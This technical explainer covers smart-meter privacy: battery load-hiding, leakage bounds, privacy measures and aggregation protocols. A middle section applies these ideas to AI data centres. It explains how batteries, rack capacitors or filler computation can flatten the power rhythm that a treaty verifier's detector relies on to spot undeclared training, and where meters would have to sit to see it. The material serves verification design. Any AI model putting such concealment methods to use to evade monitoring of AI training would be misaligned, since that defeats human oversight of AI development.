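A deterministic policy does not help here. If the controller draws one unit whenever the battery is empty and nothing whenever it is full, the reading does not depend on the current demand. But the battery is always empty after a demand of 1 and always full after a demand of 0, so each reading reveals the demand one step earlier. Over $T$ steps, the leakage rate is at least $1 - 1/T$.

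A better policy tosses a coin whenever the battery leaves it a choice.

| Charge | Demand | Drawn from the grid | Next charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 or 1, by coin toss | 0 or 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 or 1, by coin toss | 0 or 1 |

If the battery is equally likely to start full or empty, all four rows are equally likely. Readings of 0 and 1 are then equally likely, so each reading has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin toss determines the reading in half of the cases, so it accounts for half a bit on average. The other half bit is information about the demand and the charge.

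Whatever the meter shows, the observer still thinks the battery is equally likely to be full or empty. A reading of 1 comes from the second row half the time, which leaves the battery empty, and from a coin toss half the time, which leaves it full. The same holds for a reading of 0, with full and empty exchanged. The next step therefore starts from the same position, so every step leaks half a bit and the leakage rate is 0.5.

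Li and colleagues get the same answer, half a bit, from a general formula. They also prove that no policy can do better, even one that uses the whole history of demand and battery charge.

### Larger batteries and more realistic demand

The general formula applies whenever demand in each step is independent of demand in the others. The lowest possible leakage rate is

$$J^* = \min_{\theta}\,\big[H(S - X) - H(S)\big],$$

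where $X$ is the demand in one step and $S$ is the battery's charge, chosen independently of $X$ with probabilities $\theta$. The difference $S - X$ is what the battery would have left if it met the whole demand itself. In the smallest case, the best $\theta$ makes full and empty equally likely. Then $S - X$ is $-1$, 0 or 1 with probabilities of one quarter, one half and one quarter. Its entropy is 1.5 bits, the charge has an entropy of 1 bit, and the difference is 0.5.

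The best policy chooses each draw from the grid at random, in such a way that the meter readings never change an observer's beliefs about the battery's charge. The readings also have exactly the same statistics as the household's demand, so an observer couldn't tell from the readings alone that the house has a battery.

Bigger batteries leak less. For six identical devices that are each on half the time, the readings would leak 2.33 bits per step without a battery. According to Li and colleagues, a battery that can run one device for five steps lowers this to 0.46, and one more unit of capacity lowers it to 0.38. If demand is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, a battery of capacity $B$ (at least 2) can limit the leakage to

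$$\frac{1}{2B\ln 2}$$

bits per step. By this formula, doubling the battery halves the leak.

Real demand is correlated from one minute to the next, since a fridge that is running now will probably still be running in a minute. Li and colleagues therefore also studied Markov demand, where the probability of each demand level at the next step depends on the current level. The lowest leakage is then the solution of a dynamic programme, which accounts for both the information each choice leaks now and its effect on later leakage.

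The key quantity is the observer's belief $\pi$, which gives a probability for every combination of current demand and charge, based on the readings so far. In each step the controller picks a rule $a$ that sets the probability of each draw for each combination. The equation to solve is

$$J + v(\pi) = \min_a\Big[I(a;\pi) + \sum_y P(y \mid \pi, a)\,v(\pi_y)\Big].$$

Here $I(a;\pi)$ is the information that the next reading reveals, and $\pi_y$ is the observer's belief after seeing reading $y$. The function $v$ measures the extra future leakage a belief leads to, for instance because the battery is probably almost empty, which leaves the controller few choices. If the equation has a solution, $J$ is the lowest possible leakage rate.

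Beliefs can take infinitely many values, so a computer can usually only approximate the equation's solution. The solution also requires accurate statistics for the household's demand. Li and colleagues leave the predictable daily pattern out of their model. *On Privacy in Smart Metering Systems with Periodically Time-Varying Input Distribution* (Liu, Khisti and Mahajan, 2017) extends the formula for independent demand to demand whose probabilities change in a regular cycle.

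More recent controllers use deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error how to charge the battery. They can learn from demand patterns too complicated for dynamic programming, and some add artificial load patterns to mislead an observer. Others use an electric car's battery and must also ensure the car is charged when its owner needs it. However, learned controllers come without a proof that they leak as little information as possible.

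### The limit no policy escapes

However clever the controller, a battery can only move energy through time. Adding up the equation for the battery's charge over $T$ steps gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} y_t - \sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t = s_{T+1} - s_1.$$

The charge always lies between 0 and $B$, so the right-hand side lies between $-B$ and $B$. Over any period, long or short, the energy drawn from the grid therefore differs from the energy used by at most one full battery:

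$$\left|\sum_{t=1}^{T} y_t - \sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t\right| \le B.$$

This derivation doesn't depend on what the load is, so it also applies to storage at a data centre. The following calculation gives the limit for a home that uses 30 kilowatt-hours a day, roughly the American average, and has a 6-kilowatt-hour battery.

| Period | Energy used | Largest possible difference | Same difference in average power |
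|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 30 kWh | 20% | 250 W |
| 1 week | 210 kWh | 2.9% | 36 W |
| 30 days | 900 kWh | 0.7% | 8 W |

The battery can completely hide the use of a kettle but can barely alter a home's weekly electricity total. Radovanovic and colleagues could identify some apartments, large homes and heat pumps from a single week's total, so a battery of this size would do little to hide the type of home or the presence of a heat pump.

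A battery also can't hide uses of energy that are large relative to its capacity. If two possible histories of demand differ in total by more than $2B$ over some period, no policy can make them produce the same readings. Suppose a family charges an electric car with 40 kilowatt-hours overnight while the rest of the house uses 4. With a 6-kilowatt-hour battery, the readings must add up to at least 38 kilowatt-hours that night, compared with at most 10 on a night without the car.

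Real batteries lose some energy, so the grid total is somewhat higher than the formula allows. An observer who knows the battery's approximate efficiency can correct for most of this.

McLaughlin and colleagues found in simulations that, over days and weeks, the readings under NILL looked much like the original load. They acknowledged that this could show whether anyone was likely to be at home.

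Man and colleagues tested an attack that uses the average power in each 15-minute window, and how much it varied, to detect when a home is empty. On one day's readings from a real home, it correctly found that the house was empty from 10 in the morning until 4 in the afternoon. Altering the readings with NILL or lazy stepping, two methods of controlling a household battery, made little difference, because both hide individual appliances without making an empty house use more power.

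Even with its limited capacity, a 6-kilowatt-hour battery can raise the average meter reading by a kilowatt for six hours. Man and colleagues used a battery of that size to make an empty house look occupied, charging the battery in patterns that copied the power use of real appliances. The battery discharged when someone was at home.

The test used a week of data from one home. The attack's overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 84% to 81%, because the home was occupied most of the time. Of the time the home was empty, the attack identified 94% before the scheme was applied and 9% afterwards. A version based on a hidden Markov model held up better, identifying 91% before and 35% afterwards. The researchers don't report how well the attack would work if the attacker knew about the scheme.

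### What the battery costs

A bigger battery gives a household more protection, but the price rises quickly with size. The home batteries that Arzamasov and colleagues listed in 2020 cost between €1,700 and €8,800, where a price was available. They returned 75% to 92% of the energy put into them.

Battery wear adds to the cost, because hiding appliance use requires far more frequent charging and discharging than backup power does. Spread over the battery's rated life, the purchase price came to 9 to 39 cents per kilowatt-hour stored. For a household that passed 5 kilowatt-hours a day through its battery, wear would cost about €160 to €710 a year. At 90% efficiency, the household would also lose half a kilowatt-hour a day.

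McLaughlin and colleagues assumed lead-acid batteries costing about $1,000, which they expected to last one or two years. Arzamasov and colleagues consider lead-acid batteries unsuitable because frequent cycling at partial charge can make them fail early. They recommend lithium iron phosphate batteries, which tolerate more cycles.

A household battery can recover some of its cost if electricity is cheaper at night. In the NILL simulations, the battery happened to shift some use out of expensive hours, which saved $2.49 to $18.67 a month, or about $30 to $224 a year. Replacing the batteries would have cost much more, at $500 to $1,000 a year. A battery controlled purely to save money would probably have saved more than one used for privacy, and that difference is an additional cost of privacy.

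### Researchers disagree about which algorithm is best

Published comparisons would give a household little help in choosing an algorithm. Arzamasov and colleagues ran seven versions of the main algorithms on 37 load curves with four real battery models, and scored the results with 25 privacy measures from earlier research. Almost every algorithm could come first or last depending on the measure and the load curve.

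Battery size also affected the rankings. Best-effort came first on average with the smallest battery and last with the other three, while NILL came first with the largest battery but sixth with the smallest. Even a small change to a measure could greatly alter a method's rank. Lazy charging came last when one measure compared changes in power, but second when it compared power levels.

Some privacy measures may be unsuitable. In a follow-up, *Evaluating Privacy Measures for Load Hiding*, Arzamasov and Böhm (2024) checked all 25 against seven common-sense requirements. For example, a good measure should indicate more privacy as a controller adds noise, and the least privacy when the readings are identical to the demand. Only five measures met at least six of the requirements.

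They then tested whether privacy measures could show when appliance use was hidden. In their artificial household, four devices took turns running, each in its own power range. One test algorithm produced completely random readings, which hide the active device. Others only swapped the power ranges, which hides nothing from an observer who knows about the swap. A form of mutual information distinguished these cases best. The usual way of estimating it, by sorting readings into bins, could be inaccurate. Comparing each reading with its nearest neighbours tended to work better.

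A measure can also mislead if it compares only how often each power level occurs in the demand and in the readings. In the smallest case, the best coin-tossing policy makes these frequencies identical, so it would be rated as offering no privacy.

The opposite mistake is to compare each reading only with the demand at the same moment. Arzamasov and colleagues say many studies use this shortcut to simplify mutual information. For the policy that repeats the demand one step late, the shortcut gives 0 bits, or perfect privacy, but the true leakage rate is 1 bit. For the coin-tossing policy, it gives 0.19 bits instead of 0.5 because it ignores what an observer can learn by combining several readings. None of the algorithms in Arzamasov and Böhm's artificial household delayed the load, so their test wouldn't have exposed this problem.

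### Why a low average can still expose one event

Even an accurate leakage rate is an average over every time step and every possible history. Suppose a meter takes a reading every minute, and a battery hides everything except whether anyone slept at home each night. If both answers are equally likely, the readings leak 1 bit a day, or about 0.0007 bits per reading.

A rare event leaks even less by this measure. If the house is empty on only one night in a hundred, revealing whether it is empty leaks an average of 0.08 bits a day, because the observer could usually have guessed correctly. Yet the observer can still identify every empty night from the readings, and a burglar may be waiting for such a night.

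Small leakage rates also add up over time. Suppose demand in each minute is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 10 kilowatts. With a 6-kilowatt-hour battery, Li and colleagues' formula gives a leakage of about 0.02 bits per minute, or 29 bits a day. In principle, that is enough to answer 29 yes-or-no questions about the household.

Li and colleagues point out that mutual information limits an observer's chance of working out the true sequence of demand. It is therefore a good measure of privacy against someone who wants to reconstruct the whole day, but most observers privacy researchers worry about want something more specific. An employer might want to know whether someone on sick leave was at home on Tuesday morning, and could find out from the meter data if that person used an oven that drew more power than the battery could supply.

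In the home where NILL worked best, only 33 of about 111,000 pairs of steps, roughly one a day, still appeared in the meter readings and were large enough to count as useful. The leakage rate can't show whether one of those 33 was the event the family most wanted to hide. Differential privacy instead limits what the readings reveal about each protected event, and some researchers have used batteries to produce the random noise it requires.

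## Could a battery hide the work of an AI facility?

A household battery can hide the use of a kettle but not a week's electricity use, because the energy drawn from the grid can't differ from the energy used by more than the battery holds. The same limit applies to a data centre, where it prevents an operator from hiding patterns that involve more energy than the battery can hold. The training cadence involves very little energy, so this limit doesn't prevent an operator from hiding it.

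### The storage needed at a 100-megawatt site

Suppose a site's accelerators, the chips that do the AI work, draw 100 megawatts while they compute. Once a second they exchange results, and their power draw falls by 30%, to 70 megawatts, for 0.35 seconds. These proportions are in line with Ko and Zhu's model of training.

The average is then 89.5 megawatts. To hold the meter reading at that level, a battery has to supply 10.5 megawatts during the 0.65 seconds of computing and absorb 19.5 megawatts during the 0.35 seconds of exchange. Each of these comes to 6.8 megajoules, or about 1.9 kilowatt-hours, enough to boil a household kettle 19 times. In general, the storage needed is

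$$E = \Delta P \, d\,(1-d)\,T,$$

where $\Delta P$ is the size of the fall in power, $d$ is the share of the cycle it lasts, and $T$ is the length of the cycle. A cadence half as fast needs twice the storage.

The hard part is the power, because the battery needs electronics that can handle nearly 20 megawatts and switch between charging and discharging twice a second.

Hiding a change in the average load takes far more energy than flattening the rhythm. If the site draws an extra 10 megawatts for a day, the battery has to supply 240 megawatt-hours to hide the increase from the meter, about 127,000 times as much.

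| Pattern to hide | Storage needed | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 MW dip in every one-second cycle | 1.9 kWh | 19.5 MW |
| one 80 MW dip lasting 30 seconds | 670 kWh | 80 MW |
| 10 MW change lasting an hour | 10 MWh | 10 MW |
| 10 MW change lasting a day | 240 MWh | 10 MW |
| 10 MW change lasting 30 days | 7,200 MWh | 10 MW |

The second row represents a checkpoint, a pause while the site saves a copy of the partly trained model. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) describes power dropping sharply at these pauses and jumping back up tens of seconds later.

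A home that uses 10 kilowatt-hours a day and owns a 10-kilowatt-hour battery can hide a change in its average load much more easily than the site can. Its battery holds a full day's use, so it could mask a 10% change for ten days. The site would need a battery of about 2,100 megawatt-hours to do the same. Flattening the site's rhythm takes only a fifth of the energy the home's battery stores, but that battery can't deliver the energy fast enough. If each home battery can handle 5 kilowatts, it would take 3,900 of them.

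The capacity limit therefore helps a treaty verifier less than it helps someone spying on a home. The energy totals that a battery can't hide are revealing in a home, but they are weak evidence of what kind of work an AI site's chips are doing. A battery also needs little capacity to smooth out the regular swings in power use that distinguish training from inference.

Flattening the rhythm also wastes energy. In the example, about 164 megawatt-hours would pass through the store every day. If a tenth of that turned into heat, the loss would be 16 megawatt-hours, or 0.8% of the site's consumption. Kimpson and colleagues also point to the price of the electronics and to wear, since the store charges and discharges once in every training cycle. But storage doesn't slow down the training, unlike most of the disguises they tested.

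### Why operators smooth their power anyway

Large loads that rise and fall in a steady rhythm are hard for electricity grids to handle. The shafts of large generators and long transmission lines have natural frequencies, and a load that varies at one of these frequencies can build up a damaging vibration. In January 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida set off an oscillation that spread across the grid and stopped only when the plant disconnected. The source was about 200 megawatts, and large training jobs could exceed that, according to *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025). The paper is by researchers from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA and is based on power readings from real training runs.

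They describe two kinds of limit that a utility may set. One restricts how fast a site's power may rise or fall and how far it may fluctuate over short periods. The other caps the strength of fluctuations within a frequency band, such as 0.1 to 20 Hz. Most of the swings in their own training data lay between 0.2 and 3 Hz. The detector that Kimpson and colleagues designed searches from 0.3 to 1.7 Hz, entirely within the utility's example band, so grid engineers want to suppress the signal that a treaty verifier would need to measure.

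Pressure on operators grew on 4 May 2026, when the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability, issued an alert telling grid companies to take seven actions on large computing loads. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) attributes the alert to sudden drops in load and significant oscillations that happen within seconds, too fast for anyone to respond. Grid companies had until 3 August to answer 33 questions, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026). They are supposed to request technical data from these sites, including how fast their power use can change, and write those requests into the terms for connecting to the grid. Limits on power swings still vary by utility.

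### Filling the dips with extra work

The quickest way to smooth a site's power is to have software give the chips pointless calculations whenever the real work pauses, so that power never drops. This method needs no storage.

The difficulty is timing the filler. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes sending each chip a tiny test calculation over and over. The filler starts if the answer comes back quickly, which means the chip is idle, and stops if it comes back slowly, which means the filler is getting in the way. The reaction takes about five milliseconds.

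Meta uses a simpler version at a 150-megawatt data centre with 83,000 GB200 chips. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filler runs all the time and backs off when its own calculations start to take longer. The filler can draw nearly 800 watts per chip, slows training by less than 3%, and completely removed the power pulses from a training run that spanned the site. But Meta's regular monitoring takes at most one reading a second, so if the result comes from that monitoring, it doesn't show whether a weak one-second rhythm survived.

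Newer chips can do something similar in hardware, by keeping their power from dropping below a set floor. Choukse and colleagues simulated a floor at 90% of the chip's rated power, using the power curve of a real training job, and found that it raised energy use by 10.5%. (In the 100-megawatt example, filling the dips completely would raise it by 12%.) Even with this floor, the chips' power can still vary by at least 20% of the rated level, because they can briefly exceed that level by 10%. If a utility allowed a 100-megawatt job to fluctuate by only 10 megawatts, the floor alone wouldn't be enough.

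### Storage in racks and at the grid connection

Storage avoids most of this waste, and some racks now come with storage built in. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes power supplies with capacitors that fill about half their volume and store 65 joules per chip. When NVIDIA fitted them to a rack training a language model, its peak draw from the grid fell by 30% and most of the rapid fluctuation disappeared.

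NVIDIA's next generation of racks, Vera Rubin, stores 400 joules per chip. NVIDIA says this removes the need for massive battery packs to protect against large power swings. It planned to start shipping the racks in the second half of 2026.

Flattening the rhythm in the 100-megawatt example takes 0.068 joules for every watt of chip power, or about 80 joules for a 1,200-watt chip. That is somewhat more than the older racks provide. NVIDIA lists 1,800 watts per chip for one version of Vera Rubin, which would need about 120 joules, less than a third of what the new racks store. Even if the chips' power fell by 80% instead of 30%, they would need only about 330 joules. Capacitors can't release everything they hold, so the real margin is smaller, but an operator who buys the new racks may get enough storage to flatten a one-second cadence without asking for it.

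The equipment's lifespan is less clear. Oracle estimates that the smoothing features in some newer NVIDIA racks last one to two years, depending on use, and considers them impractical as a long-term solution. Choukse and colleagues also note that the chips' power floor has limited durability and includes a counter for its remaining life. They considered its expected life reasonable compared with a chip's typical five years, but wanted evidence from real training jobs.

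Operators can also install batteries where the site joins the grid. Most data centres already have backup batteries that last for minutes, and these store far more energy than the rhythm involves. But they aren't meant for constant smoothing, as *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) explains, so operators would need dedicated ones. The battery company Fluence already advertises its product for this purpose in its *Vera Rubin DSX AI Factory Reference Design*.

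Engineers debate where to put the storage. Choukse and colleagues prefer the rack, because a battery at the grid connection leaves all the equipment inside the site exposed to power swings. The Stanford paper *EasyRider* also favors the rack, adding that a single large battery is a single point of failure. Its rack-level prototype, which combines a battery with a passive filter, spread sudden changes in power over 30 seconds or more. For larger sites, Choukse and colleagues recommend site batteries as well as rack storage. The location of the storage matters to a verifier because it determines where the rhythm can still be measured.

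### What a flat reading would mean

A treaty power meter at the grid connection could therefore record a nearly flat load from a site that is training a large model, even if nobody there meant to conceal anything. Faster meters wouldn't help. *Monitoring Oscillations from Large Data Centers* (Jenkins, 2026) finds that the most reliable way to assess power oscillations from data centers is to combine phasor measurement units with recordings of the electrical waveform, which capture fast oscillations that the units miss. On the grid side of a good smoother, that equipment would record the same flat load in finer detail.

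A smoother at a site that has declared only inference would be weak evidence of undeclared training. The Uptime Institute reports that inference doesn't create power patterns like those of training, which suggests that such a site wouldn't need a smoother, but NVIDIA lists both kinds of work as causes of large swings. Even if the Uptime Institute is right, a site running only inference could still have a smoother, because operators buy racks with the capacitors already inside and the same site can switch between the two kinds of work, as Meta's can.

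An operator could meet a utility's limits without removing the rhythm, though. If the utility allows 10 megawatts of fluctuation, the operator could shrink the 30-megawatt swing in the example to a third of its size and do no more. A slow smoother also leaves some of the swing. Suppose the power drawn from the grid follows the site's load gradually, closing 63% of any gap between the two in 10 seconds and 95% in 30. The remaining swing is then roughly the 6.8 megajoules stored in each cycle divided by 10 seconds, or about 0.7 megawatts.

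It is unclear whether a detector could still find such a remnant. The detector that Kimpson and colleagues designed compares each frequency with the others in the same 16 seconds, so shrinking all the site's fluctuations by the same factor wouldn't change the score until the meter's own noise hid them. Real smoothers shrink fast swings more than slow ones, and the verifier would have to recalibrate the detector to allow for that. The rhythm will be harder to find if the smoothing acts only on the training chips while other loads keep fluctuating. No published study appears to have tested this detector on a site with the smoothing equipment that operators now install.

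### Moving the meter behind the store

Kimpson and colleagues suggest two ways to deal with an energy store that flattens the load completely. The verifier can put a meter between the store and the accelerators, where the power still rises and falls, or on the store itself, which has to charge and discharge at the training cadence to cancel those swings.

The second option works because of simple addition. For storage connected alongside the data centre, *Mitigation of Datacenter Demand Ramping and Fluctuation using Hybrid ESS and Supercapacitor* (2025) writes the power drawn from the grid as

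$$P_{\text{grid}} = P_{\text{DC}} + P_{\text{ESS}} + P_{\text{SC}},$$

where $P_{\text{DC}}$ is the data centre's load, and $P_{\text{ESS}}$ and $P_{\text{SC}}$ are the power going into a battery and a supercapacitor, a device that stores less energy but responds faster. In the 100-megawatt example, the grid meter reads a constant 89.5 megawatts. A meter on the store reads −10.5 while the chips compute and +19.5 while they exchange results. Subtracting the store's reading from the grid's gives back 100 and 70 megawatts, the original load.

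So a verifier with meters on the grid connection and on the store learns as much as one with a meter on the accelerators. A meter on the store alone would be less intrusive, because it would show the rhythm but not the average power. If a system has two kinds of storage, the verifier has to meter both. *Grid-Mode-Aware AI Data Center Power Smoothing* (2026) describes a system that divides the smoothing between a battery and a supercapacitor partly by speed, so readings from the battery alone might show little of the rhythm.

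Where the verifier can still measure the rhythm depends on the equipment.

| Type of smoothing | Where the rhythm remains measurable |
|---|---|
| battery at the grid connection | on the battery, or anywhere between it and the chips |
| battery in a rack or row | on that battery, or between it and the chips |
| capacitors in a rack's power supplies | inside the rack, between the capacitors and the chips |
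| filler work or a power floor | possibly nowhere outside the chip |

The reply does not cover the last row, because a chip that fills its own dips draws steady power from the start. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, raising the power in the low phase towards that of the high phase never hid a run from the detector. But the simulated phases still varied from cycle to cycle, and only measurements on real hardware can show how much of the rhythm remains when a chip runs filler work. Filler also makes it harder to compare a site's energy use with its declared work, because the operator can attribute unexplained energy to filler.

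### The price of a closer meter

If the battery is at the grid connection, the operator loses little privacy when the meter is moved between the battery and the facility. One meter still covers the whole site, and it records the load curve that the verifier would have received without a battery.

Storage inside the racks is a bigger problem. With 72 chips of 1,800 watts in each rack, the 100-megawatt example would have about 770 racks. Meters inside them could show which racks are busy and when each job starts and stops, which would reveal information about individual customers at a site that rents out computers. The meters would also sit inside equipment that the operator has good reason to keep inspectors away from.

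The verifier may not need to monitor every rack. During a large synchronised run, power draw rises and falls together in all the racks the run uses. If half of the facility's racks are taking part, the chance that ten racks chosen at random are all outside the run is only about one in a thousand, provided the operator can't steer work away from the monitored racks. Small runs could still go undetected.

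The meters can also be slow. The simulated detector still works when readings are averaged over half a second, which leaves less than 0.1% of any power swing faster than 1,000 Hz. This averaging would remove most of the fine detail in recordings like those of Gargiulo and Kulp. A closer meter would therefore reveal more about where work is happening without necessarily revealing more about the calculations.

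All of this assumes that the verifier knows about every energy storage device behind the meter. An agreement that specified only "a meter at the grid connection" would be out of date as soon as the operator bought racks with built-in storage. It would be safer to require a meter between the chips and any energy storage, with inspections to check that there is no storage between that meter and the chips.

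### Could smoothing protect legitimate secrets?

An operator has legitimate reasons to hide the cadence of its power draw, because it may reveal details of a model. The operator and the verifier could agree on a battery of known capacity to smooth the draw, and the verifier would read only the meter between the battery and the grid.

The battery's capacity would then limit what the smoother could hide. With a 10-megawatt-hour battery, two histories of the site's load can't produce the same readings if their energy use differs by more than 20 megawatt-hours, so a 10-megawatt change would leave some trace if it lasted longer than two hours. The operator could keep the load's rhythm and short pauses private, but the verifier could still follow the site's average power from day to day.

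An agreed smoother does well on the secrecy test but fails the verification test on its own, because training and inference at the same average power would look alike. The verifier would need other evidence of undeclared training. Kimpson and colleagues list several possible sources, including activity logs kept by the chips, taps on the network between them, staff interviews and whistleblowers, but note that each relies on hardware or people under the operator's control. The smoother therefore makes sense only if the verifier trusts one of these sources enough to give up the rhythm of the power draw.

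An operator worried mainly about outsiders can put the smoother to better use by having the treaty meter on the facility's side of it and the utility's meter on the grid side. The grid then gets a steady load, and anyone who obtains the utility's data learns little about the training run. The smoother doesn't interfere with verification, because the verifier can still see the rhythm of the facility's power draw, but it also doesn't protect the operator's secrets from the verifier.

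## Does adding many loads together protect any one of them?

Adding loads together obscures each one by mixing it with the others, whereas a battery obscures a load by changing when energy is drawn from the grid. Aggregation costs almost nothing, because a meter on a street's supply cable already records the sum of the homes. According to Jawurek and colleagues, utilities can use such sums to forecast demand, settle accounts between suppliers and generators, and detect theft by comparing the cable's meter with the total of the homes' meters.

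Researchers use the word "aggregation" both for this blurring and for cryptographic protocols that let a utility learn the sum of many readings without seeing each one. Asghar and colleagues distinguish cryptographic privacy, in which a calculation reveals nothing except its result, from statistical privacy, in which the result reveals little about any individual. A protocol can provide the first without the second. If all but one family on a street are on holiday, the sum is that family's load curve plus the consumption of a few fridges, so even a cryptographically flawless protocol would expose the family.

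### Three meters and their masks

*Privacy-friendly Aggregation for the Smart-grid* (Kursawe, Danezis and Kohlweiss, 2011) describes protocols in which each meter adds a random number, called a mask, to its reading before sending it. The masks in a group add up to zero, so they cancel out in the total.

1. Every meter has a secret key and publishes a matching public key. By combining its own secret key with another meter's public key, it calculates a shared key that only the two of them know.
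2. For each new reading, both meters in a pair scramble their shared key together with the reading's serial number. They get the same random-looking number.
3. One meter in the pair adds this number to its reading, and the other subtracts it.
4. The utility adds up everything it receives, and the numbers cancel.

The arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock, so the size of a masked reading reveals nothing. The real limit is $2^{32}$, about 4.3 billion, but this example uses 10,000. Suppose meters A and B share the number 4,821, A and C share 7,306, and B and C share 2,954.

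| Meter | Reading (W) | Mask | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 4,821 + 7,306, which wraps to 2,127 | 2,427 |
| B | 1,200 | −4,821 + 2,954, which wraps to 8,133 | 9,333 |
| C | 500 | −7,306 − 2,954, which wraps to 9,740 | 240 |

The three values sent add up to 12,000, which wraps to 2,000, the true total. Meter B's reading cannot be worked out from 9,333 alone, because any reading could produce that value with the right mask. The masks have to change every time. If B used the same mask twice, the difference between its two messages would equal the change in its power, which is almost all that Hart's method of recognising appliances needs.

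In *Implementation of Privacy-Friendly Aggregation for the Smart Grid*, Defend and Kursawe ran this protocol on 100 commercial meters with a Dutch utility. A masked reading was no larger than an ordinary one, and the load on the meter's processor rose only from 30.02% to 30.11%. Groups were limited to 27 members because the list of keys had to fit into one message, although the processor could have handled about 300.

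Homomorphic encryption achieves the same result by letting anyone combine encrypted readings into an encryption of their sum, without decrypting any of them. Whoever holds the decryption key must not have access to the individual encrypted readings, since the key would decrypt those too. Garcia and Jacobs used this technique in an early metering protocol in 2010. Kursawe and colleagues objected that the protocol required heavy computation on the meter and that the volume of messages grew with the square of the group's size.

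### Missing meters and dishonest ones

Masks designed to cancel each other do so only if every meter in the group reports. If meter C sends nothing, the messages from A and B add up to 1,760 instead of 1,500. The error of 260 comes from C's missing mask, and its size depends on the random numbers used.

If a meter fails, partners that hold its keys can step in for it. But a utility that falsely declared a working meter dead might obtain its mask and uncover its reading. Jawurek and Kerschbaum complained that earlier protocols could not tolerate failures, needed two-way communication, or became less accurate as more meters failed. *Privacy Friendly Aggregation* (Hoepman, 2017) proposes protocols that survive a preset number of failures, even partway through a round. *AggFT* (2021) describes a protocol that provably finishes under stated assumptions about failures and works with either masks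 or homomorphic encryption.

Collusion is harder to fix. If B and C tell the utility their readings, it can subtract their combined 1,700 from the total of 2,000 and learn A's. In general, the protocol hides an honest meter's reading only among those of the other honest meters. Defend and Kursawe warn that a utility could get the same result by adding nonexistent "ghost" meters to a group, or by sending out new software that switches the masks off. Kursawe and colleagues suggest keeping a tamper-evident record of each group's members that households could audit.

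A home that opts out of the group total can end up with less privacy than if it had joined. If the cable supplying the street has its own meter and only one home opts out, the utility can subtract the group's total from the cable's reading to get that home's load.

Masking also makes it harder to identify customers who cheat. If a meter reports too little, the group's total falls short of the cable's reading, but nobody can tell which meter is responsible. Two colluding customers can even shift consumption from one to the other, for instance to exploit different prices, without changing the total.

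### How many homes make a crowd?

The Energy Networks Association, a British industry body, concluded in 2015 that adding the loads of just two homes together gave customers enough privacy. In *Two Is Not Enough*, Buescher, Boukoros and colleagues (2017) tested that claim with a guessing game. The attacker receives one day's load curve from each of two homes, then the sum of one of those curves and the curves of other homes, and must guess which of the two curves the sum includes.

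The main data set covered 707 American homes, with readings every 15 minutes. The best of the four attacks used a fairly simple method: it found the peaks in each curve, compared the shape around them with the same stretch of the sum, and chose the home that matched better. The researchers played 5,000 rounds for each group size and reported the attacker's advantage, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for always being right.

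| Homes in the sum | Advantage | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 97% |
| 5 | 0.79 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 82% |
| 23 | 0.5 | 75% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 65% |
| 92 | 0.2 | 60% |
| 258 | 0.1 | 55% |

Adding more homes to the group protected privacy better than taking readings less often. With two homes, the attacker was still right about 75% of the time when readings came every four hours.

Some individual appliances also remained detectable. In another version of the game, the two curves came from the same home on the same day, but one left out a single appliance. The attacker could detect an electric furnace in sums of more than ten homes. An appliance's peak power draw was a better predictor of how easily it could be detected than its average draw.

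The game favors the attacker, who knows the exact curve to look for. When the attacker knew only one curve and had to say whether it was in the sum, the advantage was smaller, though still significant with 20 homes. The game is also too hard in one way, because it covers only one day and a utility records the same homes every day. If an attacker could play it on 25 days and the results were independent, a 60% success rate each day would make the majority answer right about 85% of the time. *Privacy-Preserving Analytics for Smart Meter (AMI) Data* (Westrich, 2025) considers a sum of 100 households very hard to trace to any one of them, and the 60% rate seems to support that for a single day.

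A treaty verifier who knows what load curve to expect from an operator's declared work could likewise repeat the test for as long as the job runs.

### The 15/15 rule

American regulators needed a rule for releasing energy data long before this experiment, and many chose the 15/15 rule. Under it, a utility may publish a group's total only if the group has at least 15 customers and none of them accounts for more than 15% of the total. Elevate, a nonprofit, traces the rule to a 1997 California ruling. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting Rules to Provide Access to Energy Usage and Usage-Related Data* (2014) orders utilities to publish monthly totals by postal code and customer type wherever the groups meet such standards. For homes, California sets a higher minimum of 100 customers, according to Luk's *An Evaluation of the Motivations Regulating the Privacy of Utility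 Customer Data*.

One objection is that two permitted releases can add up to a forbidden one. *Differentially Private K-means Clustering Applied to Meter Data Analysis and Synthesis* (2021) shows this with simple algebra. If $q$ is the average of $P$ homes and $q'$ is the average after one home has left the group, that home's load is

$$x_0 = Pq - (P-1)q'.$$

Suppose 16 homes average 1 kilowatt, and the 15 that remain after one leaves the group average 0.95. The totals are 16 and 14.25 kilowatts, so the home that left drew 1.75 kilowatts. Both groups could satisfy the rule.

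Ruddell, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Guidance on the usability-privacy tradeoff for utility customer data aggregation*, criticise the rule as both too strict and too lenient. They consider it too strict because a single very large customer, known in the industry as a whale, can push a group over the 15% limit, which forces the utility to withhold the whole group's data. Dropping the whale from the group doesn't necessarily protect it, since anyone who finds the full total in another report can subtract the group's reduced total to get the whale's usage.

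They also consider the rule too weak for everyone else. In a group of 15, no customer can use more than 2.25 times the average, so the published average gives a fair idea of each member's use. They propose at least 50 customers, with none using more than 50% of the group's total. In data from Los Angeles, their rule reduced the electricity data that utilities had to withhold by roughly a factor of ten.

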